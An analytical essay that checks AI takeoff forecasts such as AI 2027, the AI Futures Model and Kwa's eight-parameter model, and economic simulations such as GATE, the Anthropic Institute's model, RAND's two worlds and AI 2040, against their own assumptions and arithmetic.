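Most of the plot of *AI 2027* happens between March and December 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the reasoning behind that pace. It assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow afterwards. For each later milestone, it estimates how long people would need to reach it without AI's help and how much AI would speed up their research.

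| Milestone | Date in *AI 2027* | Speed-up of research | Years to the next milestone without AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5x | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25x | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250x | 95 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000x | |

A superhuman coder matches the company's best programmer and works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies of it for each of its researchers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard in all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median one, measured in doublings of skill. Superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every cognitive task.

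The speed-up rises gradually from one milestone to the next. If it goes from *m*₁ to *m*₂, growing by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, then work that would take people *H* years takes

*H* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

years. The four years of human work between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher then take 4.8 months. The next two intervals take 3.6 and 1.9 months, so the whole takeoff lasts about ten months. The scenario allows nine, in which the company does research that would have taken people 118 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gives a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to after 2100.

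The scenario is therefore consistent with its supplement, but the supplement's inputs are mostly informal judgments. To estimate the fivefold speed-up from superhuman coders, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster, while people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They then multiplied together their guesses about the gains from the extra coding. For example, they guessed that temporarily giving all of a company's experimental computing to its most urgent project would speed up research 1.5 to 3 times. The product was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

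For the superhuman researcher, a similar calculation gave a speed-up of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high. Two estimates based on surveys were 26 and 24, and they took the agreement between the two as a reason to trust both. But both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, which came from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rest of the estimate of 24 came from five current or former employees of AI companies, whose answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20. Both estimates also have 90 percent ranges that extend from below 10 to above 100.

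### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project adopted a single model in place of both the supplement and a separate model that had forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. The new model's simulations go through three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The model starts from the trend in METR's time horizon for coding tasks. A forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model converts that horizon into effective compute. Effective compute grows more slowly if chips, money or staff become scarce, and faster as AI helps with research.

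In most versions, each doubling of the horizon also takes less effective compute than the one before. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. Replacing this assumption with a steady exponential trend, and changing nothing else, moved the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034 under Kokotajlo's parameters.

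In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Automated coding lets a company write and launch experiments almost instantly, but limited computing power still restricts how many it can run. With better taste, the company makes more progress per experiment, so research can keep speeding up after faster coding has stopped helping much. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's.

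The third stage runs from there to superintelligence and beyond. Its speed depends on whether taste improves fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which is a version of the condition that *r* be above 1.

In the newer model's median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last if only research taste improves. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings take more than four years in the newer model and under seven months in the older one. Takeoffs in the newer model are faster than this comparison suggests because the model also includes growth in computing power. The doublings get shorter in 38 percent of its simulations, and in 17 percent they shorten at least as fast as in the older model.

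The AI Futures Project does not simply adopt the model's output. Its forecasters adjust the results for whatever they think the model leaves out, and Lifland's adjustments in December 2025 were large:

| Forecast | Model with Lifland's parameters | After his adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of the Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile for that date | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
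| Superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

He moved his forecast for the Automated Coder later, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and because AI companies might run short of training data. He forecast a faster takeoff because AI would also help design and produce chips, which the model ignores. Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the range on both sides. He trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on the arrival of the Automated Coder, and he expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more over the following year than new data.

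In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives early and takeoff is then fast, so a test of the scenario against this model has to estimate the chance of both. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 9 percent chance that the coder would arrive by the older model's median date, and a 38 percent chance of a takeoff as fast as the older model's median. If the two were independent, both would happen in about 3 percent of simulations. But they are correlated, because parameters that make AI more helpful to researchers both bring the coder forward and shorten takeoff. Doublings shorten faster than in the older model's median case in 35 percent of simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, about twice the share among all simulations. The chance of both is therefore between 3 and 9 percent. Under the project's own model at the end of 2025, the scenario was unlikely, though well within the range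 of possible outcomes.

### A model with eight parameters

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. Kwa objected mainly to the larger model's sensitivity to the time horizon. Changing only the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of that horizon becomes can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter well.

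The simpler model leaves out the time horizon and instead follows the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, which multiplies research labor by 1/(1 − *f*), or twofold at 50 percent and 100-fold at 99 percent. Software efficiency *S* then improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1−*β*)

where *L* is human labor, *C* is computing power, *α* and *ζ* measure how much each contributes, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The automated share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, which closes the loop.

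The date depends heavily on how steep that curve is. Kwa assumes that raising the automated share from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. With a middle value of about 17, going from 50 to 99 percent takes roughly 500,000 times as much. Kwa also assumes that, at the start of 2026, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that pace, a 500,000-fold increase takes five years. If AI could do half of research tasks at the start of 2026, it would reach 99 percent in early 2031. If it could do only a quarter, it would reach 99 percent in 2032.

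Kwa's simulations, which include the feedback from automation, give a median date of late 2032. This is slightly later than the steady-growth calculation because computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and ideas get harder to find. The date therefore does not depend on a runaway feedback loop. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

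That conclusion is too confident for a model that Kwa built in about 15 hours with what METR calls educated guesses, some of them from earlier AI forecasts. Its agreement with the AI Futures Model is also weak evidence, because it started as a simplification of that model. No one can test it against past data either, since AI automated very little AI research before 2025. The model does show that 99 percent automation in the early 2030s doesn't require the most disputed assumption about time horizons. But it can't be used to predict how fast takeoff would be afterwards, because it leaves out research taste.

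### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The time horizons of new AI systems had kept growing at the fast pace that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered his target for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he changed this to one year. If the horizon starts at one working hour, three years is 12.6 doublings away and one year is 11. On a steady exponential trend, his two changes together would shorten the wait from 69 months to 44. The lower target accounts for about six to nine of those 25 months,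 depending on the doubling time, and he could not have determined how far to lower it from any measurement of AI progress.

In its next update, released after *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project added two more ways of estimating the Automated Coder's arrival date. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the other uses revenue.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, from the summer of 2026 to the spring of 2028. In the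 table, only one estimate changes at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift is now 1.2x | 33 |
| Uplift is now 4x | 13 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| The Automated Coder needs 32x | 25 |

All of these dates fall between the second half of 2027 and the first half of 2029. This range is much narrower than the two decades that one time-horizon parameter can produce. That is a good reason to prefer uplift if anyone can measure it, but the measurements so far are poor. The 1.2x is the top of the range found in a METR study. METR thought this range was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4x is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees.

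The growth rate also comes mainly from Anthropic. Its staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Because the newer model was above the company's long-term trend, the AI Futures Project adjusted the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees exaggerated AI's contribution by the same factor both times, the growth rate would still be right. But the surveys differed, since the first covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. Small errors also matter when uplift is low. If the first figure had been 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the unadjusted doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of two.

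The revenue method relates a leading company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Unlike extrapolating revenue over time, this method allows for slower revenue growth if computing power grows more slowly and holds back AI progress. It leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of computing that serves customers, so the forecasters assume revenue now grows fivefold to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

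They combine the three methods and give uplift the most weight. The methods give similar dates, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three. With parameters from a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, the combined model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60 percent.

### Time to train the next model

The same update corrected a mistake that had made takeoff too fast. In earlier versions, a better algorithm improved the company's AI researchers immediately, whereas a real company would first have to train a new model with it. The AI Futures Project now simulates the training of the leading model explicitly, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. It began this work for *AI 2040*, to estimate how limits on computing power would slow AI progress.

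Halstead suspects that real research contains other delays of this kind, so in a quarter of his simulations he makes AI take at least six months to go from the Automated Coder to the level of top experts in every field. He also shortens many of the longest takeoffs, because AI should eventually speed up chip production, an effect the model still leaves out.

These forecasts can be used to test *AI 2040*, in which the AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing. To meet that date, takeoff would have to last between one and a half and two and a half years from Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median for the Automated Coder, but six months at most from Lifland's mid-2030 median. In December, Lifland gave only a 30 percent chance to a takeoff of less than a year, so the date fits Kokotajlo's forecast much better than his. Both forecasts now assume that companies go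 as fast as the technology allows, so the model's dates will be too early if regulation, caution or public opposition slows them down.

### Working backwards from *AI 2027*

A modeler can also start with a scenario's dates and solve for the inputs they require. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in August. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this step would take people four years, with an 80 percent range of 1.5 to 10 years. They also give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The table applies their formula to several possible speed-ups.

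| Speed-up of research during the step | Human research that fits into five months | Time needed for four years of human research |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 5x to 25x | 4.2 years | 4.8 months |
| Rises from 5x to 8x | 2.6 years | 7.7 months |
| Stays at 5x | 2.1 years | 9.6 months |
| Rises from 2x to 8x | 1.5 years | 13 months |

With Kokotajlo and Lifland's speed-ups, the step fits in the interval only if it would take people no more than about 4.2 years, barely above their median. The 8x is Davidson and Houlden's median for the initial speed-up. It is probably too low here, since their AI copies are only as able as the researchers they replace, while a superhuman researcher matches the best person in the company. In the row with a constant 5x, the company trains no better model until the end of the step. Five months would then cover only about half of the work, so the scenario requires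 the company to train and deploy improved models along the way.

The next interval is harder to defend. In *AI 2027*, the company goes from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher between August and November, while the speed-up rises from 25x to 250x. At those speeds, the company does about 16 years of human research in three months. Whether that is enough for the step depends on *r*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland define here as the number of times AI's research productivity doubles when total research doubles.

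They assume that the field has done ten years' worth of research when AI matches the company's median researcher, and that the best researcher is about five times as productive as the median. To match the best researcher, total research has to grow by a factor of *a* = 5^(1/*r*). Going from there to the superintelligent researcher takes twice as many doublings, so total research has to grow by a further factor of *a*², which takes 10*a*(*a*² − 1) years of human research.

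| *r* | Human research needed | Time needed in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 16 years | 3 months |
| 4 | 18 years | 3.5 months |
| 2 | 89 years | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 520 years | 8 years |

The scenario's dates require an *r* of about 4.3. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median estimate is about 4, which is close to what their dates require. Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2, and the top of their range is 3.6. If *r* were 2, the company would need an average speed-up of about 360x during those three months, instead of 64x, to meet the November date.

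The two estimates of *r* measure somewhat different things. Davidson and Houlden express improvements in AI as a larger number of equally able researchers, while Kokotajlo and Lifland count overall research productivity. The two pairs also disagree about how to value new abilities. Most estimates of software progress measure how much less computation a newer algorithm needs to match an older one. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this leaves out things the older algorithm couldn't do with any amount of computation, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for new abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this too little. Growth in computing power, which the supplement leaves out, would also make the November date somewhat easier to reach.

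Direct tests of AI's research taste could narrow this disagreement, because the AI Futures Model uses the rate at which taste improves to estimate takeoff speed. In early results from one such test, by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. After seeing the results, Lifland raised his estimate of taste's improvement rate by about a tenth, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo left his unchanged because it was already higher.

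## Simulations of the whole economy

A takeoff forecast can give dates for when AI will gain certain abilities without working out who pays for the chips, what happens to wages, or how much people can consume while industry builds robots. Whole-economy models work these out together. In such a model, money spent on data centers cannot also be spent on houses, and workers who lose their jobs have to find others or live on something besides wages. A scenario whose growth, investment and employment figures each pass a separate test can still fail in a whole-economy model if those figures rely on using the same output twice.

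### How GATE works

*GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, links three modules in a loop. In the AI development module, investment pays for chips, chip factories and data centers, and for research that makes hardware and software more efficient. Together these determine how much effective compute the world has.

The automation module turns effective compute into work. AI can do more kinds of tasks as training runs grow, and using more compute to run a model can partly make up for less training. Compute not used for training runs "digital workers", which are perfect substitutes for people at any task AI can do. The economy therefore has to divide its chips between widening the range of tasks AI can do and getting more done in each.

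In the macroeconomic module, digital workers, people, ordinary capital and natural resources together produce output. Households consume part of it and the rest is invested, including in AI, which feeds back into production. Users can choose between two extreme assumptions about displaced workers: they all move smoothly to tasks that AI can't do yet, or they all leave the labor force for good.

An imaginary planner makes every investment decision. In the basic version, the planner knows from the start how much computing each level of automation will take, and maximizes the present value of a typical household's consumption. Epoch AI chose this setup to avoid guessing how AI companies would compete. The setup probably overstates investment, because real investors don't know whether AI will pay off and can't collect all the gains if it does. Users can correct for this with two optional settings.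 One gives investors uncertain beliefs that they revise as AI develops, and the other makes the planner ignore some of the benefits of research.

Adjustment costs stop the planner from building decades' worth of data centers in the first year. They make new capital more expensive the faster the economy adds it, just as transformers and electricians become more expensive when many companies want them at once. For example, if this extra cost rose with the square of the amount built in a year, spreading a project evenly over two years would halve the extra cost.

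### GATE's default results and actual spending

Under the default settings of *GATE*, the economy grows 6 to 60 percent a year during automation, which is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent. Full automation arrives in 2034, when world output is ten times its starting level, an average growth rate of about 29 percent a year. Wages rise sharply at first and collapse some time after full automation. Even with modest returns to research, the economy gains enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, although the model assumes that enough compute can automate any task.

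The fastest of these growth rates, GATE's peak during automation, is below the 70 percent a year that world output averages in *AI 2040* during the 2030s. GATE's economy grows more slowly even though its AI needs no robots to do physical work.

The planner's spending is even further from reality than the growth rates. At the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Total world investment is about a quarter of output, so AI would take roughly four fifths of it. Actual AI capital spending was close to $1 trillion a year in May 2026, less than 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI found that US spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of the country's output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent.

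Spending has at least moved in the model's direction. Epoch AI described investment of 10 percent of world output as about 50 times the early 2025 level, which implies that investment was then about 0.2 percent of output. The share has since roughly quadrupled to about 0.8 percent, if both figures cover the same kinds of spending. If it doubled every year from mid-2026, it would reach 10 percent around the start of 2030.

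World output has shown no such acceleration and still grows about 3 percent a year. This counts against GATE's default timeline, in which world output grows 23 percent in 2027. It doesn't refute the model's account of investment, because GATE's planner also spends heavily before AI produces much.

### Objections to GATE

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin reviewed the model on their podcast soon after its release. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), they put the chance of growth of 20 percent or more in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell said the easiest way to get it would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026. He also pointed out that industries, including mines where people dig by hand, would on average have to produce about a quarter more in a single year. AI companies could hardly make up for slow growth elsewhere, since an industry that accounts for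 1 percent of output would have to grow to 21 times its size in a year to add 20 percentage points to overall growth.

Their criticism of the automation module matters more for other uses of the model. GATE converts effective compute into automated tasks with an S-shaped curve, and Benzell saw no real justification for the shape. He also had no idea where GATE got its starting assumption that machines already do 10 percent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share is 81 percent for American business, but they include tasks that machines took over long ago.

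GATE also uses a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. Benzell and Fradkin found this implausible, since washing a customer's hair and cutting it are more closely related than trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Fradkin conceded that macroeconomists often make this simplification. He was more worried that automating a task may add very little output. Software writes most of their podcast's transcripts, but without it they would probably have published none, so it saves them almost no labor.

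Epoch AI concedes much of this. When it released the model, it called the immediate $20 trillion unrealistic and listed among the model's limitations the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment. It also noted that GATE leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes growth too slow. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI adds that the results depend on the chosen assumptions, are not its own forecasts, and are much less reliable as numbers than as a description of how the parts interact. Some results may be errors, because a computer has to search for the planner's best path and can settle on a wrong one. To check for this, Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results jump.

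This is a reasonable defense, but it means a scenario can't fail just because its growth rate differs from GATE's. The model is more useful for testing the order of events. A scenario in which AI transforms the economy before anyone has spent heavily on computing would be hard to reconcile with GATE under almost any settings.

### The Anthropic Institute's model

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a model by Korinek and colleagues that calculates the effects of AI on American output, wages and jobs up to 2030. The researchers choose the path for AI themselves, and the model has no planner or investment loop.

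They describe the path with five inputs: the share of tasks AI affects, how widely people use AI for those tasks, how much it raises productivity in each task, the share of its use that automates work instead of assisting workers, and the number of new tasks for people that appear per automated task. For example, if AI affected 40 percent of tasks, people used it for half of that work, and 60 percent of this use were automation, AI would have automated 12 percent of all work. Two more inputs describe how hard it is for the labor market to adjust.

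The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which originally comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Jones, a co-author of the model, uses 0.3 in his work with Tonetti, and other estimates go above 1. The model also applies 0.5 to AI and human work of a single type, so if AI reviews some contracts and lawyers review others, a large supply of cheap AI reviews does not easily make up for a shortage of human ones.

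AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. People who lose these jobs look for work mainly in the rest of the economy, and this can take a long time, since a software engineer may struggle to become an electrician. If employers are slow to cut wages, more of the adjustment comes through lost jobs.

Korinek and colleagues run three scenarios and give no probabilities for them:

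| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with an economy without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Growth | AI adds less than half a point | | 15% a year |
| Jobs | Unemployment 0.1 points higher | Cognitive employment falls 4% | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labor share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Since output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, workers' total income is 1.32 × 45/60, or 99 percent of what it would be without AI if labor's share had stayed at 60 percent. Owners of capital receive about 80 percent more. Although workers as a group gain nothing, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher.

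The task formula shows that the output figure is reasonable for this much automation. Workers in cognitive occupations earn about two thirds of American pay, so half of their work accounts for about 20 percent of all spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, making that work free would raise output by 25 percent if the displaced workers stayed idle and by 56 percent if they all moved to other tasks and did them equally well. The model's 32 percent is between the two, as expected when many people are still looking for jobs.

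Growth reaches 15 percent because this gain arrives quickly. Almost all of the difference from an economy without AI appears after 2027, so output gains most of the 32 percent in about three years. The same gain spread over ten years would add less than 3 percentage points a year to growth. Growth in the extreme scenario therefore depends mainly on how fast offices adopt AI, and it would slow again if automation slowed.

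The model leaves out several things that could speed up growth. AI never learns to do physical work, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold it back and discoveries do not speed up automation. Korinek and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound. Korinek's simulation with Davidson and Halperin does include the feedback from discoveries to automation.

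Other omissions make the results too favorable. The model has no financial crises, and people who lose their incomes don't cut spending in ways that put others out of work. A displaced worker who finds a job in the other group of occupations immediately earns the going wage there, although in reality people who change occupations often take a large pay cut.

The AI industry's spending offers some evidence on which path to expect. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a calculation that assumes this investment is rational and estimates how large a boom would justify it. In a standard investment model, output in 2030 is 5 to 58 percentage points higher. The lower figure, which Windfall Trust considers the most useful for decisions, falls between the modest and substantial scenarios. The higher figure is well beyond the extreme scenario and requires further productivity booms that Windfall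 Trust calls speculative. Both figures assume that companies are right about the returns, but investors in railways and telecommunications were often wrong about theirs.

### Why GATE grows faster with the same automation

GATE gives automation as a share of all tasks, while Korinek and colleagues give it as a share of cognitive work. In the extreme scenario, almost half of cognitive work is automated, which is a little under a third of all paid work, weighted by pay. In GATE, automation rises from 10 percent of tasks in 2025 to 100 percent in 2034. If it rose evenly, it would reach 30 percent in 2027, though an S-shaped curve probably puts it lower. The American economy therefore grows 15 percent a year in the extreme scenario, while GATE's world economy grows 23 percent with about as much automation or less.

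The supply of capital probably explains most of the difference. With a third of paid work automated and an elasticity of 0.5, the task formula allows output to rise 25 percent if nobody builds more machines and displaced workers stay idle. If machines are unlimited and workers move to other tasks, output could rise 3.75-fold. In GATE, output moves quickly toward the higher figure because the planner invests a fifth of output in AI. In the Anthropic Institute's model, capital grows only as its return rises, so part of the demand for machines raises the income of the people who already own them.

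The planner invests so much because AI will soon be able to do everything, including work that would need robots in reality. Korinek and colleagues don't model such a future or saving decisions, so nobody in their economy builds data centers in 2027 to prepare for full automation in 2034.

GATE also treats AI as a closer substitute for people than the Anthropic Institute's model does. Its digital workers are perfect substitutes for humans in any task AI can do, so adding more of them can make up for any shortage of human workers in that task. The Institute's model sets the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work of the same type at 0.5, so a company that has automated half of its contract reviews is still limited by the other half. GATE's hardware and software research also makes the next round of automation cheaper, a feedback loop that the Institute's model lacks.

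A scenario writer who projects 15 percent growth in 2030 has to defend the assumption that companies will hand over office work to AI very quickly, but doesn't need to assume robots or unusual behavior from investors. A writer who projects 23 percent growth in 2027 also has to defend an investment boom about 20 times larger than the one under way in 2026.

### RAND's two worlds

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two kinds of AI rather than two speeds of adoption. In its growth model, researchers produce ideas, which raise productivity. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them, so human population growth limits progress. In Agent World, AI can also work and do research by itself, and companies can make as many copies as their computing power allows.

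Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo simulation of Agent World and Tool World from 2025 to 2045. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median difference of 2.6 points. Agent World's growth averaged 4 to 6 percent a year, while tools added about 0.2 points to ordinary growth. By 2045, Agent World's output was about 3.6 times Tool World's, although the report also describes the difference as "three times" and "nearly four times".

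The average ratio of 3.6 is a poor guide to a typical run. If Tool World grows about 2 percent a year, a constant lead of 3.8 percentage points makes Agent World only 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and the median lead makes it 1.7 times as large. A ratio of 3.6 would require a lead of almost 7 points. The average ratio is probably this high because a minority of runs grow extremely fast, which raises it far more than the average growth rate. In some of these runs, Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger.

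Agent World usually grows faster than Tool World, which is unsurprising, as Sytsma acknowledges, because Tool World is by definition short of people. Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of runs, in which AI agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. The results are more informative about why growth varies within Agent World. It depends most on how much computing it takes to run one agent and how much of its income the economy invests in computing. Where AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce by 2045, growth is 25 points or more above Tool World's. When research is only partly automated, the advantage is much smaller.

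So explosive growth is possible in RAND's model, but only in the tail of the distribution and after people have almost disappeared from research. These runs also assume that AI is safe, that companies can adopt it without major transition costs, and that discoveries follow from research effort as they have in the past. Sytsma calculates that giving up Agent World would cost 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output, depending on how much people dislike risk. The calculation leaves out the dangers of autonomous AI, so staying with tools would be justified only if the gains in safety, stability or equality were worth at least that much.

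### The economic model behind *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project built its own model for *AI 2040*, with Romeo Dean leading the work on computing and economics. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, the group calls the model "relatively scrappy", says its members are not economists, and invites others to do better. It would especially like a full model of how quickly robots could multiply.

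In the scenario, AI systems and robots learn to do most jobs, replace the people who do them, and then build more chips, factories and robots. Governments limit this growth by selling permits for computing power and robots, and most of the money goes to citizens as a dividend. How fast the economy grows therefore depends on how quickly machines can build more machines and how many permits governments issue.

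*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide that draws on the October version of the scenario, gives some of the results. Output grows about 50 percent in 2032. AI and robots' share of all labor, weighted by economic value, is 20 percent in 2032 and 85 percent in 2035. The AI Futures Project is uncertain about these numbers but confident that AI will transform the economy.

*AI 2040* has output growing 50 percent in 2032, which is high for an economy where machines do only a fifth of the labor. If labor earns 60 percent of income, that fifth accounts for 12 percent of spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, making it free would raise output by a total of 14 to 29 percent, depending on whether the displaced workers find other work. The scenario's growth in that one year is almost twice the higher figure. Building more machines could make up the difference, since unlimited machines would raise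 output to 2.6 times its old level, but industry would have to multiply its capital very quickly. The scenario's growth in 2032 therefore depends mainly on how fast industry can build.

That construction can be checked against the scenario's computing power. In *AI 2040*, world computing capacity reaches the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, a standard AI chip from 2022, in 2034. According to Hamamoto, the scenario's computing declarations imply a price of about $6,400 per H100 equivalent around 2030. If the price keeps falling by Dean's factor of 1.4 a year, the whole stock is worth about $100 trillion in 2034. If the economy kept growing at 3 percent, that would be two thirds of a year's world output, more than any plausible investment boom could pay for. On the scenario's own growth path, it is about a tenth. The world can afford the computing if the growth happens, but the growth depends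 on the computing, so neither figure is evidence for the other.

The dividend is harder to reconcile with the rest. It rises from $45,000 for each American adult in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. Alexander reported a larger rise in July, before the AI Futures Project revised the scenario. For 270 million adults, the total goes from $12 trillion to $270 trillion. American output was about $30 trillion in 2025. If it grows 3 percent a year until 2031, 50 percent in 2032, and then doubles every year, it reaches about $440 trillion in 2035, and the dividend is around 60 percent of that.

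An economy that doubles every year also has to invest a large share of its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the fastest doubling time for an autonomous robot economy between 0.5 and 0.82 years. If those rates require industry to reinvest everything it produces, doubling once a year takes between 50 and 82 percent of output. These shares would be slightly higher if machines wore out faster with heavier use. The investment and the dividend together exceed the economy's total output, so Americans would have to put between a fifth and 70 percent of their dividends back into new machines, or foreigners would have to finance them. People with a million dollars a year might well save that much, but the growth figures then depend on those savings.

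Employment raises a similar problem. The scenario's dashboard now has the share of Americans with jobs falling from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038, which is hard to reconcile with 8 percent in paid work in 2036–37. If the people who still have jobs do essential work that machines can't do, the 17 percent figure makes the growth harder to explain, because more of the economy would depend on human labor. On a path to a 200-fold rise in output during the 2030s, output would be up between 50- and 100-fold in 2038. With 17 percent employed, that requires an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 even with unlimited machines, compared with the 0.57 that the 8 percent figure required.

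### The dispute with Séb Krier

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, criticized *AI 2040* soon after its release. The AI Futures Project quoted him at length and replied point by point in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). Krier doesn't expect growth of 50 percent in 2032. He argues that the economic model moves far too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and properly integrated into companies, and then to machines that reproduce themselves. In his view, the scenario stacks one disputed assumption on another "like a highly leveraged bet".

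According to the response, Krier merely asserts this and ignores the project's published arguments for fast adoption and explosive growth. The response also corrects his claim that AI companies receive all the profits in the scenario. The project expects them to profit most, but it also expects large profits for chipmakers such as Nvidia. The response adds little to the earlier arguments about growth, and the comments below it contain a more useful exchange on the subject.

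A member of the project suggests that Krier probably doesn't believe AI will ever be able to run the whole supply chain for robots and chips. If it could, any reasonable model would predict fast exponential growth. A commenter objects that people who doubt explosive growth often agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about what would happen next. The project member has found instead that people who cite real-world obstacles usually turn out to expect weaker AI. The member also allows that Krier might accept 50 percent growth eventually and only expect delays.

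Delays alone can change the result of a scenario with dates. If robots in *AI 2040* took three years longer to become reliable, legal and widely used, but output otherwise followed the same path, world output would rise about 30-fold in the 2030s instead of 200-fold. Krier is therefore right that the project needs separate evidence for how long each of these steps takes. But he offers no estimate of his own, and a 30-fold rise would still be far more than he or most economists expect. Pethokoukis also doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50 percent growth in one year, and according to Hamamoto he would consider even 50 percent over five years extraordinary for a rich country. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output rises nearly that much, by about 43 percent from 2026 to 2030, if growth without AI is 2 percent a year.

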